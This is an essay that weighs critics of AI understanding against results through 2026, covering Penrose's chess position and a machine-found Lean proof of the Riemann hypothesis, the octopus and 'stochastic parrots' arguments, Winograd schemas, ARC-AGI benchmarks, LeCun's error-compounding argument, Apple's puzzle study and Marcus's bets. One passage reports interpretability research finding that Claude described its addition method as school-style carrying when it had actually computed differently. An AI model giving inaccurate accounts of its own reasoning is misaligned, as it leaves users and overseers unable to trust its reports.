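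In the talk *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, Penrose argued from chess as well as mathematics that understanding differs from computation. In 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published a chess position meant to defeat computers. White can draw with only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and more pawns. Doggers, in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*, reported that the chess program Stockfish 8 still rated White's position as hopelessly lost after five minutes. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* quotes the institute's explanation that the three bishops force the computer into a search that exceeds "all the computational power on planet earth".

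A good player sees that Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind the pawns and that all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. This is a fair example of Dreyfus's point that people don't rely on search alone, but it is poor evidence that understanding can't be computed, because a programmer could turn the player's explanation into a test and add it to a chess program.

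### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It implies that the number of primes up to n differs from a standard estimate by little more than the square root of n. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the square root of a trillion is only a million. For generations mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their subject.

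On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's LLM. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that it proves the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's mathematical library, and ran it through several checkers written in different programming languages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported a separate check, which found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

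Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's announcement at length. Alpöge wrote that he had wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and had found the right setting for them, and that from there Claude "far outpaced" him. He gave an example that he expected to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. The proof links a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested that for a sum of length X the chain should have √X links. Penrose thought that this sort of contribution, an idea about how a proof should work, required understanding.

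The proof doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, or anything that follows from it. The theorem concerns statements that have no proof in a given formal system. Lean is a formal system, and a program could in principle find any proof in it by listing all possible texts in order of length and checking each one. But such a search could not in practice reach a proof of 17 million lines, because of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described. Something had to pick out the few promising steps. Penrose believed that choosing them takes understanding and that no computation can supply it. He has to give up one of these beliefs, because either a computation has supplied understanding or a machine can do mathematics at the highest level without it.

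His best defence is that a human was involved. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, holds that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, considers it unclear how to divide the credit. This defence works for the Riemann hypothesis but not for AI mathematics as a whole. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of work and the 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those problems were less famous but had also been open, so the models could not have copied the answers from their training data.

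None of this refutes Penrose's claim that no algorithm produces exactly the truths that mathematicians could establish in principle. Maudlin's objection shows why nobody could test that claim by watching what machines do. A person can understand only questions of limited length and gives only finitely many answers in a lifetime, so some program would give the same answers, if only by looking them up in a gigantic table. Penrose replied that such a table would be exponentially larger than anything in a human head, and that its author would need understanding to fill it in. He was right that nobody could build one, but the objection requires only that such a table be possible in principle. No record of human or machine performance could therefore show that the human ability is uncomputable. Penrose's theory that consciousness depends on undiscovered physics in the brain has not been refuted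 either. But his forecasts about conversation and mathematics, which made his position testable, have failed.

Some philosophers deny that Alpöge and Claude's work is a proof in the full sense. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that proofs have traditionally been something mathematicians can grasp and share, and that this one gives them no such insight. Alpöge published no readable version. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first put its length at more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000. De Toffoli and Duede have a good point about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't help Penrose, because whether people understand a proof is a different question from whether a machine can find one. People are also making progress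 with the proof. Within two days Rubinstein had posted a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide is unfinished, because it derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen statements in classical terms and does not fully prove any of them.

A better reason for caution about machine reasoning in general is that mathematics suits these systems unusually well. As Neuroskeptic points out, Lean rejects every false step, so Claude could try many approaches and build on whatever passed. Biology and politics have no such checker. The proof is therefore strong evidence that a machine can reason at length about new problems when it can test its own work, but weaker evidence that it can do so in subjects where such tests aren't available.

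### The octopus

Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Koller, of Saarland University, made a narrower claim. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they argued that a system trained only on the form of language, such as written text, cannot learn meaning. They were objecting to researchers who credited language models with understanding.

Bender and Koller asked readers to imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is excellent at statistics and learns to predict how B replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, though A may accept a reply like "Cool idea,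 great job!" Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them for defence, and the octopus can't help.

The argument behind this story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it. Bender and Koller write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs that each match an expression in E with an intent in I, which is what a speaker wants to communicate. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill object that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words.
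2. A language model sees only the expressions. The main objection is that text includes more than that. A programming manual, for example, often prints a piece of code next to the result of running it.
3. Nobody can work out the intents from the expressions alone. Against this, critics argue that what people write depends on what the world is like, so a learner that predicts text well enough may have to model the things that the text is about.

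Bender and Koller did not say what score a model would have to reach, but they gave two examples in appendices. They prompted GPT-2, OpenAI's best model of 2019, with a plea for help from someone who is being chased by a bear and has only sticks, and it continued with irrelevant remarks. When given the words "Three plus five equals", it failed to produce the right answer. They considered this arithmetic problem beyond GPT-2 and, they argued, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only on text.

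GPT-3's results refuted the claim about arithmetic before the conference paper appeared. OpenAI described the model in May 2020, and it too had learned only by predicting text. Given a few examples, it solved every two-digit addition problem in the test and 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about the bear, such as backing away slowly and using the sticks to look larger.

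A defender of Bender and Koller has two possible replies. The first is to deny that good answers show any grasp of meaning. Bender and Koller anticipated this by arguing that A makes sense of the octopus's messages and wrongly assumes that the octopus did too. But if no answer could ever be good enough, the failures with the bear and the sum don't support the argument either, and it reduces to Searle's thesis with an octopus in place of the Chinese room.

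Defenders of the argument can also reply that today's models learn from more than form. Developers train them on human ratings, images and the results of running code, and many models can use tools. The 2020 paper already allowed that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data, so this reply was not invented afterwards to save the argument. It protects the argument from most evidence about current chatbots, but it doesn't protect the claim about addition, since GPT-3 had neither this extra training data nor tools. It also makes the argument much less important in practice, because the argument no longer applies to the systems that people use.

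### "Stochastic Parrots"

Bender's best-known phrase, "stochastic parrots", comes from a different paper. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell asked whether language models could be too big. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's research group on the ethics of AI, and Gebru lost her job there in a dispute over the paper. Most of the paper concerns costs, training data and bias, and later researchers could check its claims about them.

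Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that one automated search for a better network design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2021, David Patterson and colleagues at Google and Berkeley calculated that this was 88 times too high for the search as Google had run it. But they also estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, so there was good reason to worry about what larger models would emit, even though the earlier estimate was wrong.

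Their warnings about data held up better. They had criticised developers for filtering web pages with a list of forbidden words, which they suspected silenced minorities. Jesse Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that this list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English from a large collection, against 6% of those in the English associated with white Americans. The warning about bias also applied to later models. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that LLMs matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and that training on human feedback made models avoid openly racist statements without removing this prejudice.

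None of these findings depends on whether language models understand anything. A model that understood everything it read could still absorb the writers' prejudices. Yet the phrase "stochastic parrot" became far better known than the findings. Bender and colleagues defined it as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to meaning. How much this rules out depends on how long the sequences are. The description is false of a model that finds new proofs if the sequences are sentences or paragraphs. If they are single words, it also fits every human author, apart from "haphazardly" and the denial of meaning. After the Riemann proof, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the phrase ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Some readers missed the irony and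 scolded him for belittling LLMs.

### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also look for evidence of meaning inside a model. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed this internal record, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It had evidently used form, the lists of moves, to reconstruct something the form was about, which counts against the third premise of the octopus argument.

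Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did similar work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial LLM. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is hard to explain as stitching together phrases. The same study also gives reason not to take a model's own explanations at face value. Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and working out the last digit separately, but when asked how, its explanation was that it had carried the one, the method taught in school.

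Other models predict well without any such understanding of what lies behind the data. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' future positions accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the forces did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law they did follow changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Accurate prediction alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned how its subject works, so researchers have to check case by case.

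Bender has not changed her position. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna called chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". In September 2026 the magazine *Undark* interviewed five experts, including Bender, on whether AI can match human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, reports that Bender thought people differ from AI in how they attach meaning to words. Downes objected that the experts described such differences without explaining their causes, and suspected that they don't know them. A defender of Bender could answer that the Othello network only mirrors the structure of a board, whereas a person who says "coconut" has dealt with actual coconuts. That difference is real, but it concerns how a speaker learned a word. To make her claim testable again, Bender would have to name something that a speaker can do only after handling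 a coconut.

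## Prediction: critics who named a test in advance

Some critics have named an ability they thought machines lacked and published a test of it before any machine could pass. This leaves a critique far more open to refutation than an argument like Searle's. How much more depends on the test, because a machine may pass without having the ability the critic had in mind.

### Winograd schemas

In 2010 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto, a specialist in symbolic AI, proposed a replacement for the Turing test. He based it on an example by Terry Winograd, the author of SHRDLU: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers seem to rely on common sense, as they do with Lenat's later sentence about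 the police.

Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern collected pairs like this, which they called Winograd schemas. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, describe the rules that excluded easier ways to answer. A pair could not be solvable from the meaning of a single word, or from words that often occur together, such as "racecar" and "fast". A sentence about women and pills broke the first rule if it said "they" were pregnant, because only the women could be. Each program also received only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a program that always chose the nearest noun would be right half the time. People were expected to get nearly all of them right.

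At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first score above chance, 57.1%, to 2018. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019. By November, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% using a language model they had trained further on about 44,000 similar problems.

The case for the test relied on the auxiliary assumption that no shortcut would lead to the right answers. Later studies cast doubt on it. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that collections of such problems contained statistical cues the writers had missed. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave models credit only if they got both sentences of a pair right, and the scores fell. Shortcuts are a problem in other fields too. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a network that was good at recognising malignant skin lesions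 partly because photographs of them more often included a ruler.

Several people had warned of this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Eduard Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it. Kocijan, who later did, was a graduate student at the time. He and his colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, concluded that the sceptics had been right and that solving the schemas is no substitute for common sense.

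The warnings came years before any program passed, so nobody invented the objection to explain away a success, though it can look that way. The designers can fairly be blamed for offering the test as a measure of understanding without deciding what they would believe if a machine passed. Another researcher, Craig Boutilier, had asked them that in 2012. The designers' verdict was also about the models of 2019, whereas LLMs now resolve pronouns in all kinds of ordinary text that nobody wrote as a test, which is much harder to explain by shortcuts.

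### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, who worked at Google and had written a popular deep learning library, published *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019. He argued that skill at a task such as chess is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, which is roughly the difficulty of the new tasks a system masters relative to its initial knowledge and the experience it needs.

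His test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background. In the second, every black area enclosed by the lines turns yellow, while any area with a gap in its outline stays black. Most people see the rule quickly. A program has to discover from a few examples that being inside something matters, a kind of relation that Rosenblatt had found "most baffling" for perceptrons.

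Chollet thought that plain LLMs, which answer at once, only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. If he was right, larger ones would do little better at puzzles unlike any they had seen. This prediction held for five years. GPT-3 scored 0% on such puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, although LLMs had become much better at almost everything else. Other methods did better. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and ARC Prize (2024), a foundation that Chollet co-founded, reported that entrants in its first contest had raised the record from 33% to 55.5%.

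In December 2024 OpenAI tested o3, an LLM trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 75.7% within the cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, but not on the ones in the test. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024).

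The result supports Chollet's diagnosis, since o3 succeeded through reasoning and not through size alone. But the first system to do well on his test was an LLM from OpenAI, which counts against a broader claim he had made six months earlier. He had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by five to ten years, partly by drawing everyone into work on LLMs.

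### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the old test but combines several rules in a puzzle. People need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. OpenAI's public version of o3 scored up to 53% on the old test and no more than 3% on the new one, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The best entry in the 2025 contest reached 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner reached 91.25% and that four teams passed the organisers' 85% threshold for the grand prize.

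Entries had to run without internet access on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open LLM and four modest chips. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design and training rather than any single component. This makes the score hard to interpret under Chollet's definition, because some of the efficiency came from the engineers. A tiny network trained from scratch for the contest scored 35.69%, many times o3's score, though nobody would call it more intelligent than o3.

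Training data may also have helped the largest models. ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of numbers, without naming the test or the colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data.

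ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of simple video games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of the ten completed. They also checked that random button-pressing would almost never solve a level. The AI's score for a level is (h/a)², up to a cap, where h is the number of actions a person needs and a is the number the AI needs. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%.

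| Model, with the date of the result | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.5% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | no comparable figure |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
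| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | no figure |

The two columns differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official test discarded this reasoning. Chollet replied that general settings open to all customers were fair, but harnesses built specifically for the benchmark were not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

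Excluding custom harnesses was reasonable, because in early trials one of them raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. But preserved reasoning only lets a model remember what it was thinking a moment ago, as every human player can, so the 99.9% is the better figure for comparing AI with people. Constantin (2026) objects in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the software made the difference, since Astra scored 96.7% in this setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is a good objection to comparing one company's adapted score with another's standard one, but a weaker objection to the claim that Astra can learn unfamiliar games.

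### Moved goalposts, or the next risk?

The foundation builds each test from tasks that people can do and current AI can't. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on that year's contest, describes the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Low scores at launch therefore result from how the designers choose the tasks and don't confirm any theory about LLMs. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports a related complaint, that the scoring formula for ARC-AGI-3 was built to produce low scores. The squaring in the formula does penalize wasted actions severely, but Astra reached 99.9% under it.

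Chollet has mostly acknowledged when AI systems passed his tests, instead of changing the standard afterwards. The ARC Prize Foundation announced months ahead that its third test would require exploration, planning and memory. It set the threshold at matching human efficiency on games new to the AI. When Astra met that threshold, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledged it and reported that the model had used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and brought forward his forecast for AGI.

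He has been less consistent about what a pass means. In 2019 he suggested that a program with human-level results on ARC could learn from demonstrations to do a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like intelligence, although he called the test a work in progress. After o3 did well, he called ARC-AGI-1 the most basic test possible and said that passing it proved only a nonzero ability to adapt. The paper on ARC-AGI-3 also claimed that reasoning models were limited to familiar fields that provided exact feedback. Within five months, Astra had learned dozens of unfamiliar games. The claim about familiar fields has therefore lost much of its support, though a defender can point out that winning a game does provide exact feedback.

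On balance, the ARC programme says each time how it could next be proved wrong, though its case against LLMs has weakened with each version. It could also end, since Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached that point, and Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise called its result impressive but no proof of AGI. The foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 and wants it to test the invention of new ideas. Most people find that hard too, so an AI's failure on such a test would show a gap between AI and ordinary people only if ordinary people passed it.

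### LeCun and the compounding of errors

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He is an insider, but he dissents from the field's dominant method. Since 2023 he has argued in talks that LLMs are bound to go wrong in long answers, because they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

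P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, (1 − e)ⁿ is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. LeCun concluded that fixing the problem would require a major redesign.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that errors are irreversible. If the model corrects 99% of them, only one token in 10,000 does lasting damage, and the probability of a correct answer is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. LeCun's argument still partly holds, because the same model would get a 10,000-token answer right only 37% of the time. To produce longer answers, it has to correct its errors more reliably.

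The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but they may be concentrated in a few hard answers. If nine answers out of ten contain no errors and 10% of the tokens in the other one are wrong, the average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of the answers are correct.

Agents' performance on long tasks in 2026 fits this picture better than LeCun's. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on whether GPT-6 amounts to AGI, reports that Astra can work alone for 12 hours with 50% reliability, but for only 70 minutes with 80%. Reliability falls with length, as LeCun expected. But if the number of steps grows in proportion to time, and each step carries the same independent risk of failure, 80% at 70 minutes implies 0.8^(720/70), or about 10%, at 12 hours, which is a fifth of the reported figure.

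LLMs got this far without the redesign that LeCun thought necessary. They still produce one token at a time, but developers have trained them to check their work and go back. Outside checks help too, such as using Lean to verify formal proofs.

LeCun did not change his mind about LLMs and left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that takes a different approach. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning had written that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it trained. Like defenders of the octopus argument, LeCun can reply that leading models no longer learn from language alone. The compounding argument is more useful to his opponents because it contains a number they can measure.

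### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of models trained to reason before answering. They used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time, and checked every move with a simulator. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river.

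Ordinary LLMs did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Beyond a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the reasoning models approached this point, they began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not acquired problem-solving skills that generalise.

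Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listing the LLM Claude Opus as his co-author. He objected that the models could not have written out the longest solutions. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, far more than fit into the 64,000 tokens allowed, and some of their answers included a note that the list was being cut short. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, the models succeeded. He also pointed out that Apple's researchers had counted it as a failure when models didn't solve the river puzzle for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three, which has no solution.

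Lawsen later said he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes. His point about the river puzzle was correct, but the output limit doesn't explain the main result. The models were already failing at around ten disks, where the full list takes roughly 10,000 tokens. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both experiments a month later. The models they tested still had trouble with about eight disks, even when allowed to solve the puzzle in stages. But those models solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs, as long as a solution existed.

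The scoring accounts for part of the collapse. A single wrong move counted as failure, so LeCun's formula applies. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would solve ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks less than 2% of the time. On a graph this looks like a sudden loss of reasoning, though the model is as accurate on each move as before. The scoring does not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, or why one of them made about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only a few in a river puzzle that takes eleven. The Tower of Hanoi appears all over the web, so familiarity is a plausible cause of the difference between the two puzzles, which is the best evidence in the study for Apple's conclusion.

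In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small LLM to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making more than a million moves without an error. They split the task into single moves and had copies of the model vote on each one. This shows that a system built from unreliable steps can be reliable, but not that the model could have planned the solution, because the researchers supplied the method and the division into steps.

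### What a good test fixes beforehand

Practical judgement is a good subject for a new test, because current evidence of it is mixed. Huxiu also describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself, and which lost $62,000 in its first four months. A critic could turn this into a prediction: "Before 1 January 2029, no LLM using only tools open to every customer will run a small shop for six months, without human decisions, and make as much profit as the median of ten beginners with the same budget. If one does, I will give up my claim that LLMs lack practical judgement." The prediction settles four things in advance:

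- **The allowed systems.** The critic has to specify the tools, memory, special training and human help that a system may have. Otherwise a success like Meyerson's leads to an argument about whether the model or the engineers deserve the credit.
- **The threshold.** A human baseline under the same conditions shows that the task is possible, which would have exposed the fault in Apple's river puzzles. Ten shopkeepers are few, so the critic should also say how to treat a narrow result.
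- **The date.** Without one, the critic's prediction can never come true. A deadline gives both sides something to lose.
- **What failure would concede.** The critic has to name the belief that a successful machine would refute, as Boutilier asked the designers of the Winograd test to do.

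## Revision after failure: keeping score of critics

Few critics write down in advance what they would concede. Most publish a claim, see part of it fail and publish a changed version, and readers have to decide whether the critic has learned something or is dodging the result. Lakatos's test is whether the new version makes further predictions that come true. Gary Marcus has one of the longest records to apply this test to. He has argued since his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks need to be combined with symbols, and he has collected language models' errors since GPT-2.

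### The problem lists

In January 2020 Marcus tested GPT-2 by having it continue short passages. When a passage put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It also wrote that someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus took the errors as a sign that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. GPT-3 came out a few months later, and in August he and Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which had a new list of passages. In one, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" after a thirsty person with a cold added a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drank it.

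In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried prompts from both lists on a newer version of GPT-3. He reported in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that it got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked, and four and a half out of six that the first GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had added the answers. Alexander expected each bigger model to fix the last set of silly mistakes and critics to find slightly less silly ones. The next model, GPT-4, fitted this pattern, succeeding on 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed, as *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported in 2023.

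In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied to Alexander that newer models had fixed some of the examples but not the underlying fault, which was that LLMs have no model of the world. He also made the good objection that Alexander had retested only prompts the old model got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed any that the new one had started to get wrong. When Davis went through the full set of GPT-3 questions, he found a more modest improvement, and some answers had got worse. The evidence was thin on both sides, partly because OpenAI had promised Marcus and Davis access in 2020 and never followed up. They had tested GPT-3 on about 150 prompts through a stranger's account.

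The distinction between an example of a fault and the fault itself is legitimate, and Alexander accepted it. If someone patched ELIZA, a primitive chatbot, so that it no longer restarted the conversation whenever a user said "hello", it still wouldn't be intelligent. But if fixing the examples doesn't count against the diagnosis, the examples can't have been strong evidence for it. In a second reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander complained that Marcus had named no kind of reasoning problem that larger models would be unable to solve. Alexander had also put the GPT questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right to GPT-3's 63%, so if such errors prove that a speaker has no model of the world, the child didn't have one either.

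### What would count as fixing the fault

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed, so the bet could not have shown whose view was right. A determined examiner could find such failures in people too.

Scott Aaronson then asked for tasks that GPT-10 would still do badly if nobody added any new ideas. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus gave a much better answer. He said he would post a video admitting his mistake if GPT-10 was only a bigger GPT-3 and could take in whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. This is falsifiable in principle, but nobody is likely to build that GPT-10. Developers have since gone beyond scaling by adding extra training and tools, so no success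 by a current model meets the condition. Marcus set the condition before most of this happened, so he did not invent a loophole afterwards. His claim about scale alone remains untested rather than confirmed.

Marcus also put 90% on AI needing a paradigm shift to reach AGI and 80% on symbols being part of the solution. Alexander put 60% and 34% on the same claims. Both thought a shift was more likely than not, so they disagreed less than they appeared to in their posts.

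The mechanism Marcus named suggests a better test of the fault. If a model only matches sequences of words, odd wording should confuse it even when the situation is simple, while a system that keeps track of the situation should cope with plain or odd wording. Examiners could write new problems after a model's release, so that it could not have memorised the answers, and put each problem in a plain and an odd version. They could add problems that older models solved, to check that the new model still solves them, and give the whole set to both the model and attentive adults. The fault would count as fixed if the model made no more errors than the adults and its accuracy fell no more than theirs when the wording was odd.

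### The bet with Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage published a bet with much clearer terms. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had just left OpenAI after six years. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. At those odds, the bet is only worth taking for someone who puts the chance of success at 10/11, or about 91%, or more. An added note warns readers not to infer Marcus's own confidence from the odds. The tasks come in three groups:

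- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and explain its plot, do the same with new novels, write obituaries and short biographies up to the standard of the *New York Times* without inventing anything, and learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases, and produce over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a customer who may know nothing about programming.
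- **The best people in the world:** write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with hardly any human help, and translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide, with wide discretion. As a guide, a task may use about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They later made the mathematical task easier, so that a program passes if it translates 20 out of 20 papers whose proofs rely on results already in formal libraries, or close to them.

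The film and novel tasks repeat Marcus's 2022 promise, but the bet drops the condition that the system be a bigger GPT-3. Dropping it makes the bet possible to settle and changes what it tests. If Brundage wins, Marcus will have been wrong about what AI could do by 2027, but he can still say that hybrids of neural networks and symbols did it. The result will also depend partly on taste, because Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win. Even if AI completes all seven of the other tasks, it must also write a prizewinning book or screenplay or make a great discovery.

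Marcus separately forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged this correct because AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but not four of the ten. Marcus deserves credit for the forecast over people who expected superhuman AI that year, but little over Brundage, whose bet is compatible with it. That bet is still open. GPT-6 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence on the video-game task, though those games are simpler than most commercial ones. The judges may have to decide whether a proof in pure mathematics counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

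### "Neurosymbolic": prediction or relabelling?

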